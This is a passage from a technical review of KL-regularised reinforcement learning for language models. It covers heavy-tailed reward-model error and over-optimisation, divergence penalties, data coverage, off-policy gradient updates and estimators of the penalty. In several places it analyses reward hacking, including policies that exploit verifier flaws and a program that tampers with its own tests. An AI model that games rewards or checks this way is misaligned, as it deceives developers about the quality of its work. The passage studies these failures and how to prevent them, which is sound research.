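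The closed-form optimum multiplies the probability of each response by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy selects for true reward as strongly as it would if there were no error. The error only increases the KL needed for that selection. If V and X are both normal with variance 1, the optimal policy raises the average of each by 1/β at a KL of 1/β². Half the rise in proxy reward then comes from true reward at every β, and at a KL of 10 nats the true reward is up by 3.2 standard deviations.

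This argument holds only if exp(U/β) has a finite average. The average is finite for normal tails, but infinite for an exponential tail when β is small enough, even though an exponential tail counts as light. The theorem as stated omits this condition.

The contrast between heavy and light tails also appears outside KL regularisation. Kwa and colleagues analyse a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only the responses with a proxy reward above a threshold t. Suppose the error is independent of the true reward V. As t rises, the average true reward falls back to the reference policy's average if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, but keeps rising if the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit.

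### The tails of two reward models

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

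They then searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly, using a method designed to find adversarial inputs. The best one scored about 2.2, but Llama would almost never write it (its log-probability was about −1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is far less reward per nat than the gains in the table.

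These measurements are reassuring about ordinary outputs but provide little evidence about the extreme tail. A sample of 16,000 texts can't show what happens once in 100 million, and the adversarial search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests also measured U rather than the error, and a light-tailed U could in principle combine a heavy-tailed V with a heavy-tailed X that cancels it, although the researchers consider this unlikely. A model with a finite context window has finitely many inputs, so its rewards always have a maximum, and the relevant question is whether they resemble a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

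### Testing the assumptions

Independence is the least plausible of the assumptions, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice. They also show that a natural relaxation fails. In their counterexample, the true reward V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The tails are light and the proxy is right on average at every level of V. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so average true reward levels off at 1 as selection for high scores gets stronger. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but it is 1 because responses at the top of the middle group need the least error to score highly.) A reward model that is most erratic on mediocre answers would behave like this. Kwa and colleagues also favour dependence between error and true reward as the explanation for experiments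 that found over-optimisation even though open reward models look light-tailed.

The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalised objective has no maximum at any β. Kwa and colleagues think that proxy reward and KL would more likely grow together during training, and that true reward might then grow too. They worry more about runs that hold the KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A fixed KL limits how far a light-tailed true reward can rise, while the proxy can keep rising through more extreme errors. They expect such a run to give up quality for these errors, but this is an informal argument from a toy model.

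Sampling also makes extreme errors harder to exploit, because training can reinforce only the responses it samples. A run that generates a million responses has about a 1% chance of including at least one of the 1-in-100-million responses in the table. This protection is much weaker if the policy can reach the extreme errors gradually, through milder versions that it does sample.

### What a bounded reward rules out

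A verifier that gives a reward of 0 or 1 has no tail, so it can't produce catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2), which is 0.07 at a KL of 0.01 nats. From 2 nats upwards the limit is no longer useful, because it is 1 or more and the average reward can't rise by more than 1 anyway.

The verifier may still accept bad responses. Suppose that on a hard problem the reference policy finds a real solution 0.01% of the time and exploits a flaw in the checker 1% of the time. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy passes almost every time, and 99% of its passes are exploits. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 4.6 nats, so the penalty is only 0.05.

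Even here, the rate of real solutions has risen from 0.01% to 1%. The exact optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, which is at least 1, so if the verifier accepts every correct answer, the optimum produces correct answers at least as often as the reference policy. True reward can still fall if an exploit is worse than an ordinary wrong answer, as when a program tampers with its own tests, or if the developers also value something that the verifier doesn't check. Real training can also end up far from the exact optimum.

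Developers can bound a learned reward by clipping it. GRPO's normalisation has a similar effect. In a group of eight, one response that scores far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of about 2.6 whether its reward is 10 or 10 million. But clipping causes problems when extreme rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both fell below the clipping limit.

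### Chi-squared penalties

KL charges for the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The chi-squared divergence charges for the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − 1

where the average runs over responses from π. Both power-law policies in the table have a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so moving to a higher threshold no longer makes the gain cheaper.

The chi-squared divergence firmly limits the rise in the average proxy reward only when that reward has finite variance under the reference policy. The rise is then at most the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy times √χ². The power law t^−2 has infinite variance, so a policy can achieve the same rise with a smaller χ² by spreading its extra probability over more scales of reward. A gain of 20 requires a χ² of about 17 if the extra probability stops at rewards of a million, and about 8 if it stops at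 a trillion. The required χ² approaches zero as this cutoff rises, but extremely slowly.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend this approach to Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²) at order 2 and KL as a limiting case. They prove that for any order above 1, a fixed divergence limits the rise in proxy reward if the probability of a reward beyond t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. This condition allows some heavy tails, such as exp(−√t), but excludes all power laws. For a tail of t^−2, Hölder's inequality still gives a limit if the order is above 2.

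The theorem limits the proxy reward but not the true reward. The selection result above implies that, when V is normal and the error is independent with tail exp(−√t), keeping only the highest-scoring responses still returns the average true reward to the reference policy's level. Preventing the proxy reward from growing without limit is therefore not enough to raise V. In their GRPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues report that higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and true reward better aligned than KL did. They had to create the heavy tails artificially, because common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

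### Coverage and too little data

A reward model can also be wrong because its training data contain too few examples of some responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) studies this problem for a fixed set of human preferences between responses from the reference policy. Its method, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) in Direct Preference Optimization with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). This amounts to penalising KL plus half the chi-squared divergence, both weighted by β.

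One example in the paper has four possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. With 1,000 labelled pairs, there is about a 14% chance that neither of the two rare responses appears in the data, in which case the data cannot show which of them is good. The table gives the optimal policies at β = 0.05 if the reward model scores the wrong one as good.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward | Probability with KL | Probability with χPO's penalty |
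|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Rare, good | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Rare, bad | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.005 |
| Common, bad | 0.499 | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The KL policy earns an average true reward of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. A larger β helps, but even the best β earns 0.03 less than always giving the safe response, a loss about ten times that under χPO's penalty. With rewards between 0 and R, the KL optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), while the limit under χPO's penalty is of the order of 1 + R/β. At β = 0.05 and R = 1, these expressions equal about 485 million and 21. The example also shows that optimising a learned reward can make a policy much worse even when the reward is bounded.

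The general guarantee depends on how well the reference policy covers the comparison policy π′, which can be any policy. The measure of coverage is C = E[π′(y)/π_ref(y)], averaged over responses from π′, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of π′ from the reference. With n labelled pairs, the policy χPO learns has a true reward below that of π′ by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n). DPO and similar methods need the data to cover every policy the model could learn, not only π′. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the model can represent the optimal policy, and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response depend on the difference in rewards. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the reward. The √(C/n) bound also requires tuning β to C, which developers don't know in advance. Without knowing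 C, they get a bound proportional to C/√n.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume neither independence nor a particular way of learning the reward. They require only that U and V have a positive correlation r on the reference policy's own outputs. If both variances are finite and the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does, then

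(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in U)/σ_U − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

where σ_V and σ_U are the standard deviations under the reference policy. The proof notes that the part of U that V doesn't explain has variance 1 − r² in these units, and then limits how far a policy with a given chi-squared divergence can inflate that part.

With r = 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at χ² = 1 must raise true reward by at least half a standard deviation. At χ² = 4, the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement in true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy makes the right-hand side positive. The theorem can therefore be used to show that a policy is no worse than the reference, but not always to find a better one.

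The guarantee is hard to use for language models because divergences over whole responses are large. The chi-squared divergence is at least e^KL − 1, so a policy 10 nats from the reference has a χ² of at least 22,000. With r = 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by 89 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed this policy any gain. Keeping χ² at or below 1 limits the KL to at most 0.69 nats for the whole response. Coverage has the same problem, since a comparison policy 10 nats away has a C of at least 22,000.

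The direct experimental evidence for replacing KL in language models is modest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. At the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five random seeds was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27) and far smaller than the gap between using either penalty and using none.

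### Penalties on visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues designed their formula for agents that act over many steps. It compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, giving less weight to later steps. The usual KL penalty compares only the choices a policy makes in the states it visits, and small changes in those choices can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

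Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action distributions, within a very broad class, can give a guarantee like theirs in every environment. For a language model that writes a single response, however, the two kinds of divergence are equal if the whole response counts as one action. If each token is an action, the two KL divergences are still equal. The distinction could matter for agents that use tools or hold conversations, because their next state also depends on something outside the model.

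Simulator results support the distinction. In the diabetes simulation, where the hand-written proxy favoured saving money on insulin, a KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the starting policy's −72,600. Penalising the occupancy of states and actions gave −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared, so nearly all of the improvement came from including states. Occupancy penalties were not always stable. In a traffic simulation, a KL penalty on states alone gave results whose standard deviation across seeds was many times their median. Occupancy penalties also rely on another trained network to estimate the divergence, so the penalty may be inaccurate.

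Later work also guards against errors in the proxy, but by means other than the choice of divergence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same correlation-based definition and uses robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst case within a set of possibilities. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model so that it does not overestimate unfamiliar responses. Policies trained with the pessimistic model did better without a KL penalty, whereas those trained with the original model did much better with one. This approach relies on the reward model being pessimistic about whatever text the policy produces, including kinds of text that its fine-tuning never covered.

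## Theory: learning from another policy's data and from estimated values

The penalised objective defines an optimal policy π*, but training reaches it only if the updates move the policy in the right direction. Ordinary policy-gradient updates do so on average when the current policy generated the data. Asynchronous generation breaks that condition, and a learned critic adds its own errors. The theory of both problems applies whether the reward comes from a learned reward model, an AI judge, a verifier or any other source. Its guarantees cover only the reward used in training, so a flawed reward model still leads to the wrong optimum.

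### The curse of horizon

The exact correction for off-policy data multiplies each response's contribution to the gradient by the importance weight of the whole response, π(y)/μ(y), where π is the current policy and μ is the behaviour policy. This weight is the product of the ratios for the response's tokens. For a response of 1,000 tokens, it is about 10^21 if every token's ratio is 1.05 and about 5 × 10^−23 if every ratio is 0.95.

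A batch will almost never contain a weight of 10^21. The weights average exactly 1 over responses sampled from μ, so a weight that large can occur at most once in 10^21 samples on average. Instead, a developer sees a batch of tiny weights with one response that outweighs the rest. If the drift is 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens and the logarithms of the weights are roughly normally distributed, the median weight is e^−10, or about 0.00005, and the average squared weight is e^20, or about 500 million. Averaging over 500 million weighted responses is then about as precise as using one fresh response.

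Researchers call this the curse of horizon because the variance typically grows exponentially with the number of steps. PPO's clipped per-token weights avoid this growth, but they don't correct for the difference in how often the two policies reach the text before the token. A prefix that μ generates often and π hardly ever generates therefore still counts in full.

### Two ways to keep the optimum in place

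Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, asked which updates at least leave the optimal policy alone. They study updates that average, over responses from μ, the product

ω(y) × (return of y − b) × ∇ log π(y)

Here ω is any weight for the whole response, and b is a baseline that depends only on the prompt. The return is either the plain reward R(y) or the penalised return G(y) = R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). An update is consistent if π* is a stationary point, meaning the average update at π* is zero.

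They prove that a consistent update must take one of two forms at π*. It can use weights proportional to the full importance weight π*(y)/μ(y), which brings back the curse of horizon, or it can use the penalised return with a baseline equal to the prompt's optimal soft value. Without a KL penalty, only the first form is possible, and the weights must be correct for every response whose reward differs from the baseline.

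The argument is short. For the average update to vanish at π*, the product μ(y) ω(y) (return − b) has to be proportional to π*(y), because the gradients of the log-probabilities cancel only when each response counts in proportion to the policy's own probability. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* gives

R(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = β log Z

for every response, so at the optimum all responses have the same penalised return. That common value, β log Z, is the soft value of the prompt. The factor (return − b) is therefore a constant. If the constant is not zero, ω has to be proportional to π*/μ. If b equals β log Z, the constant is zero and the update vanishes for any ω and any μ.

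Two answers are enough to check this. Suppose the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The optimal policy then gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The penalised return of the good answer is 1 − log(0.731/0.5) = 0.620, and that of the bad one is 0 − log(0.269/0.5) = 0.620. The average return is therefore 0.620 and both advantages are zero, whatever mixture of the two answers the data contain.

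The table shows the same example away from the optimum. The baseline is the average penalised return in the data. The last two columns give the average push on the good answer's logit, the score that the softmax turns into a probability.

| Current policy | Return of good answer | Return of bad answer | Push, data split 50/50 | Push, data split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
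| (0.731, 0.269) | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.412 | 1.609 | −0.30 | −0.11 |

When the policy overshoots, the KL penalty makes the bad answer's return higher than the good answer's, which pushes the policy back. The behaviour policy affects how quickly the learned policy converges but not what it converges to.

This does not happen without the penalty. Consider three answers with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a fixed data set that contains them in the proportions 10%, 60% and 30%. The average reward is 0.46. With that as the baseline and no importance weights, each update changes the three scores in the proportions +0.054, +0.084 and −0.138, whatever the current policy is. The updates never shrink, and the second answer eventually becomes and stays more likely than the first because the data contain more of it. Fresh data would correct this, because once the policy almost always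 gave the second answer, its average reward would be about 0.6 and only the first answer would have a higher reward. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that favours no answer, even the fixed data have their resting point at π*, which gives the first answer a probability of 98%.

Cao and colleagues call the update with a group-mean baseline the group-relative policy gradient, and describe it as a variant of GRPO. Unlike standard GRPO, it puts the penalty inside the return, does not divide by the group's standard deviation and uses no importance weights. The theorem does not cover PPO or standard GRPO, because they weight each token separately.

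### The same update as a value method

All penalised returns are equal at the optimum, so training can aim directly at making them equal. Cao and colleagues show that their update is, up to a constant factor, gradient descent on the variance of G among responses to the same prompt. In the two-answer example, this variance is a parabola in the log odds of the answers, with its minimum at π*. For a neural network, the variance is a more complicated function of the parameters, and the paper has no theorem about how training proceeds.

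The variance also links the update to an older family of methods, which learn value estimates by reducing Bellman residuals. A soft Bellman equation sets the value of choosing a token equal to the immediate reward plus the soft value of the text that results, and the residual is the amount by which an estimate violates the equation. Cao and colleagues connect their update to Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization, a method by Yuan and co-authors that sums the residuals over a response and squares the total. In the sum, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

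V(x) − G(y)

the estimated soft value of the prompt minus the penalised return. The best choice of V(x) is the average of G, and the squared total then becomes the variance. Intermediate value estimates can't corrupt this objective, because they cancel. An ordinary critic, by contrast, learns from its own estimate of the next state, so an error at one token can spread to the tokens before it.

### Coverage

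Training may not reach a stationary point. If every response in the data gives the good answer, all advantages are zero and every policy is a stationary point. If 1% of the responses give the bad answer, the push toward the good answer is about 25 times weaker than with an even split, for the same gap in returns.

The loss also does not restrict responses that are missing from the data. If the example had a third answer, with the same reference probability as the others but no appearances in the data, the variance would still be zero whenever the first answer was e times as likely as the second. A policy could therefore give the third answer 99% of the probability and still fit the data perfectly. A network could drift to such a policy without any change in the training loss, because every change to its weights for the sampled answers also affects the others.

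Cao and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires all-policy coverage. For every policy that the model could represent, including those never reached in training, the chi-squared divergence from the data, summed over token positions, must stay below a constant C. The shortfall of the loss-minimising policy from π* is then at most proportional to √((1 + C)/n) for n prompts. Long responses make C very large, as they do for the other chi-squared guarantees. The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains π* and that the total log-ratio to the reference is bounded for every policy in the class.

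Covering only the optimal policy π* is easier. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, recalls that in text generation, if the total reward lies between 0 and H, π* gives each response at most e^(H/β) times its reference probability. With a verifier the limit can be far lower, because the formula for π* also limits this ratio to one divided by the reference policy's pass rate. On a problem that the reference policy solves 20% of the time, no response becomes more than five times as likely at any β. With a learned reward model, the ratio has no similarly low limit at small β.

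### A lower baseline as pessimism

When a policy trains on fresh responses of its own, a baseline that is wrong by the same amount for every response to a prompt adds noise but doesn't change the average update, because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over those responses. It does not average to zero over another policy's responses. If the baseline is too low by δ, the update gains δ times the gradient that supervised training on those responses would produce, so the policy imitates them a little. If the baseline is too high, the error pushes the policy away from every response in the data, and the probability it removes goes to text that nobody has scored.

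Cao and colleagues study the lower baseline, following an algorithm by Arnal and colleagues called asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE). AsymRE uses the plain reward, to which Cao and colleagues add the KL penalty, which their proofs require. In the example with a missing third answer, any δ above zero lowers that answer's score until the policy abandons it. This is pessimism, the rule in offline reinforcement learning of assuming the worst about whatever the data don't cover. The paper makes this connection exact by proving that, under its conditions, the shifted update solves a game in which an opponent picks the least favourable reward model that still fits the data.

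With the shift, the trained policy competes with any comparison policy that the data cover well, so the data no longer have to cover everything the model could learn. But the shift also biases the trained policy towards the behaviour policy. In the two-answer example with evenly split data, δ = 0.1 lowers the resting point for the good answer from 0.731 to 0.714. The theorem uses a shift proportional to 1/√n, which is only about 0.004 for 10,000 prompts with eight responses each. The proof also requires the policy class to contain suitable blends of any two of its members, formed by multiplying powers of their probabilities, and the class of policies a network can represent may not meet this requirement.

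Pessimism matters most when rewards are noisy and β is small. Liu compares two estimators for problems with finitely many states and actions. The plug-in estimator computes the optimal policy as if the averages in the data were exact. Pessimistic soft value iteration subtracts a penalty from each estimate, with larger penalties for actions with few samples. Liu proves that the plug-in estimator can fail on data from the reference policy when β is small and many actions are rare, even if the data cover the optimum well.

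For example, suppose one action has half of the reference probability and succeeds 90% of the time, while 1,000 rare actions share the other half and each succeed 50% of the time. The data contain each rare action once. About 500 of them succeed, so their estimated success rate is 100%. At β = 0.01, the plug-in policy gives these 500 actions almost all the probability, so it succeeds only half the time. The pessimistic estimator lowers the estimates for actions seen only once, so its policy still favours the reliable action.

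### Anchoring the penalty at the behaviour policy

Another group of methods uses the behaviour policy itself as the reference in the KL penalty. The optimum of that objective is proportional to μ(y) exp(R(y)/β), and taking logarithms gives one equation for each response:

β log(π(y)/μ(y)) = R(y) − c

where c is a constant for the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proposes to fit this equation by least squares on the behaviour policy's own responses, and calls the framework KLPO. The gradient is the gap between the two sides multiplied by ∇ log π(y). It is the gradient of the penalised objective with the importance weight removed.

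The ratio π/μ still appears in the equation, but only as a logarithm. For the response with a ratio of 1.05 at each of 1,000 tokens, the importance weight is 10^21 and its logarithm is 49. At β = 0.01 the left-hand side is 0.49, which is on the same scale as a verifier's reward. The method also tolerates small errors in recorded probabilities fairly well. If the generation software's log-probabilities are off by 0.001 per token in the same direction, the error over 1,000 tokens is 1 nat, which shifts the left-hand side by 0.01 at the same β.

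Computing the constant c would normally require averaging exp(R/β) over all possible responses. Zhang shows that if c is fitted along with the policy, it equals the average reward plus β KL(μ ‖ π), and the loss becomes the variance of R − β log(π/μ) across responses to the same prompt. At the level of whole responses, KLPO is therefore the update that Cao and colleagues analyse, with μ in place of π_ref. It needs at least two responses per prompt, because with only one, the group's average equals that response's own value and the update is zero.

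Several published methods fit the same equation with a different signal on the right-hand side. Zhang distinguishes each method's exact objective from the loss used in practice.

| Method | What the log-ratio is fitted to | How the practical loss relates to the exact one |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Rate at which the response wins against others | Sets the constant c to 1/2 |
| GPO | Expected preference score | Sets c to 0 |
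| REBEL | Difference in reward between two responses | Needs no c, because it cancels in the difference |
| BPO | The behaviour policy's advantage at each token | Linearises the loss and approximates the KL |

The proofs require bounded rewards that depend only on the prompt and the response, and two policies that give positive probability to the same tokens. They also require complete responses that haven't been filtered by outcome, and the probabilities the generation software actually used, including temperature and any other adjustment. Discarding responses that time out would count as filtering by outcome if hard problems time out more often. Zhang leaves convergence analysis and large-scale tests to future work.

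Moving the anchor also means that the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the starting model. If every round fitted the response-level equation exactly and the next round started from the result, the policy after k rounds would be

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(kR(y)/β)

A hundred rounds at β = 1 thus produce the same policy as a single penalty towards the starting model with β = 0.01. If a developer relies on the moving anchor alone, each round weakens the constraint towards the original model, and with a learned reward this brings back the problem of extreme errors. When old data is replayed, each checkpoint that generated some of the data defines its own target, and the trained policy settles on a compromise that depends on the mixture of checkpoints.

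### When the fitted constant is wrong

In *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) work out what the same regression aims for when the right-hand side is a fixed advantage A(y) with an imperfect baseline. Write ρ(y) for π(y)/μ(y). They find that a stationary policy satisfies

log ρ(y) + τ ρ(y) = A(y)/β

where τ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. The sign of τ depends on the average of exp(A/β) over the behaviour policy's responses.

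If that average is 1, then τ = 0 and the target is the usual exponential. A lower baseline raises the advantages and makes τ positive. The term τρ then accounts for part of a large advantage, so ρ grows roughly in proportion to A/β rather than exponentially. With two equally common answers, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.1, the KL optimum puts 0.005% of the probability on the wrong answer. Setting the baseline β below the average reward, as Sakhi and colleagues recommend, raises this to 0.9%. The policy then loses little expected reward if the rewards are right, and still has room to recover if they are wrong.

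A baseline that is too high makes τ negative, and the target becomes more extreme than the exponential of the advantages. The target also becomes more sensitive to small changes in A/β. The sensitivity of ρ to A/β is ρ/(1 + τρ), which for a response with ρ = 4 rises from 4 at τ = 0 to 20 at τ = −0.2. The denominator reaches zero at τ = −0.25.

This result explains why two existing methods, A*-PO and OAPL, in practice use a much larger temperature for the baseline than for the penalty. Both estimate the constant c from a group of responses with the formula β log(average of exp(R/β)), which makes exp(A/β) average exactly 1 within each group. But a response's advantage depends on which others are in its group, and Sakhi and colleagues prove that after averaging over groups the value is below 1, in the unstable range. Raising the baseline's temperature moves the baseline down towards the plain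 average reward and τ back towards positive values. The plain average reward is always on the stable side, because the correct constant exceeds it by β times a KL divergence.

Experiments on mathematics problems agree with this account. The lowered baseline remained stable at small β and with stale data where the group formula failed. But Sakhi and colleagues tested the formula with one temperature, not the separate temperatures practitioners use.

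### Random tool outputs

An agent that searches the web or runs code receives text it did not choose. Penalised returns are then no longer equal, because two runs with the same choices can end differently. Cao and colleagues note that π* is in general no longer a stationary point of their update.

If an agent at the optimum has a search that succeeds half the time, its expected penalised return might be 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure, whatever it writes next. The baseline is then 0.5, so every token after a success gets an advantage of +0.4 and every token after a failure gets −0.4. On fresh data the resulting updates cancel on average in each state. On stale data they move the policy towards the behaviour policy after a successful search and away from it after a failed one, even though the agent was already optimal.

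KLPO's response-level target has a related flaw in that it may be unattainable. It assigns more probability to entire runs with high rewards, including runs that went well only because the search succeeded, but no policy can make the search succeed more often.

Zhang's token-level version avoids both problems. Its target at each position is the behaviour policy's next-token distribution, tilted by that policy's own advantages. Zhang proves that the final reward can replace those advantages, so that no critic is needed, if the update subtracts from each token's ∇ log π its average over the behaviour policy's next-token distribution. The difference averages to zero in every state, so a lucky or unlucky search can multiply it by a larger or smaller number without changing the average update. One response per prompt is enough, and an incorrect baseline adds only noise.

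The average requires the behaviour policy's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every generated token, which take a lot of storage. Estimating it from a few extra tokens drawn from that distribution keeps the update correct on average. Storing only the most likely tokens and merging the rest also saves space, but the cancellation is no longer exact and the update's target may not be stationary. The proof also fails if each response's loss is divided by the response's length.

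Randomness also weakens coverage. In text generation, a bounded reward bounds the log-ratio between π* and the reference for a whole response. With random transitions, each piece of bad luck adds to the log-ratio. For example, when a tool keeps failing, the agent must repeatedly choose a sensible next step, and each choice makes the run less typical of the reference policy. Liu proves that a power law replaces the fixed bound. If an event has probability p under π*, its probability under the reference is at least a constant times a power of p, where the constant and the exponent depend on H/β. If the exponent were 2 and the constant 1, an event that occurs in 1 of every 100 runs of the optimal agent might occur in 1 of every 10,000 runs in the reference data.

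### When errors in value estimates average out

A penalty towards the previous policy has an advantage when a critic supplies the values. Let q_k(s, a) be the estimate in round k of the reward that follows from choosing token a in state s. If each round maximises estimated value minus β times the KL from the previous policy, the new policy is proportional to π_k(a|s) exp(q_k(s, a)/β). Applying this rule repeatedly from π_0 gives

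π_(k+1)(a|s) ∝ π_0(a|s) exp((q_0 + q_1 + … + q_k)/β)

The policy depends on the sum of all the estimates so far, or equivalently on their average. In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) prove a performance bound for this scheme that grows linearly with the horizon, while earlier bounds grew with its square. In the bound's error term, the estimation errors average out instead of accumulating. According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020), the method converges when errors are independent and centred on zero, whereas standard approximate dynamic programming does not.

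Suppose one token is better than another by 0.05, and each round's estimate of the difference has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A policy that follows only the latest estimate ranks the wrong token higher in 43% of rounds, however long training continues. Averaging all the estimates so far reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.03 after 100 rounds. A policy that follows this average ranks the wrong token higher 5% of the time after 100 rounds and almost never after 1,000.

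Averaging does not remove a bias that is the same in every round. If one token's true value is 0.05 lower than the other's, but the critic overrates it by 0.1 in every round, the average estimate favours the worse token by 0.05. The sum of the estimates also keeps growing, so the policy gives that token more and more probability. At β = 1, if both tokens start out equally likely, the worse one is 148 times as likely as the better one after 100 rounds.

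The independence assumption is doubtful for language models. A critic usually continues from its previous weights and trains on similar prompts, so its errors in one round resemble those in the last. The dependence is even clearer for a frozen reward model, which gives the same response the same wrong score in every round, so averaging cannot remove the error.

If the only penalty is towards a fixed reference, with strength β, the optimal policy in each round is proportional to π_ref exp(q_k/β). It depends only on the latest estimate, q_k, so errors are not averaged across rounds. Adding a penalty of strength λ towards the previous policy averages them partially, because the influence of an old estimate is multiplied by λ/(λ + β) each round. With λ = 0.09 and β = 0.01, this factor is 0.9. Averaging then reduces independent errors to no less than about 23% of their single-round size, however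 many rounds are run. The policy still stays tied to the reference at strength β. These formulas assume exact policy updates, which the network can only approximate.

### References that are nearly certain

The reference policy can itself destabilise training. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose actions are continuous numbers. The reference was a normal distribution over actions, fitted by a network to expert demonstrations. They prove that the gradient of the penalised objective contains the term

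(a − m)/σ²

multiplied by the penalty's coefficient, where a is the action, m is the reference policy's mean and σ² is its variance. For an action 0.5 away from the mean, the term is 50 at a variance of 0.01 and 500 at 0.001. As the variance approaches zero, the gradient grows without limit.

Small variances arise in ordinary training. Rudner and colleagues found that the fitted networks became most certain in states far from the demonstrations, where their predictions were worst. To isolate the effect of variance, they fixed a reference whose mean actions reached 60% of optimal performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. Lower variances produced larger penalties and gradients, and returns stagnated or collapsed. Still smaller variances caused numerical overflow. The gradients of the critic's loss grow similarly as the variance shrinks, because the critic learns values that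 include the penalty.

Setting a minimum variance prevents the overflow, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards bad actions in unfamiliar states. On a task of opening a door with a simulated hand, all the network-based reference policies had a minimum variance of about 0.01. Policies trained with them succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. Success reached nearly 100% when the reference kept the same mean actions but took its variance from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data.

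The explosion should be milder for language models because tokens are discrete. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it one in a million, the log-ratio is 13. If the reference probability is one in a trillion, the log-ratio is 27, so a reference probability a million times smaller only about doubles the penalty. The full problem returns if the reference gives a token exactly zero probability, or if the training code uses the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. The other half of the finding may apply more directly to language models. A reference model that is confidently wrong on unfamiliar text will pull the policy towards its mistakes, even if gradients don't explode.

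## Experiments on how the KL penalty is computed

The theory assumes that each update follows the gradient of the penalised objective. The KL divergence is an average over every possible response, so training code can't compute that gradient exactly. Instead, it estimates the penalty from sampled tokens, in one of several ways. With the same model, data and β, training can run smoothly with one method, while another has no regularising effect and a third pushes the policy away from the reference.

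The experiments below on mathematics, number puzzles and code all used verifiers, so they can show whether a penalty keeps training stable but not whether it protects against errors in a learned reward model.

### Three estimators and two places to put them

For a sampled token, let r = π_ref(y_t | s_t) / π(y_t | s_t), the reference policy's probability divided by the current policy's. The usual estimators are named after a blog post by John Schulman:

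- K1 = −log r
- K2 = (log r)² / 2
- K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 averaged over tokens sampled from π equals the KL divergence by definition. K3 adds r − 1, which averages to zero, so K3 is also unbiased. K1 is negative for any token to which the policy assigns a lower probability than the reference does, whereas K3 is never negative. K2 is biased, but its average is close to the KL divergence when the two policies are similar.

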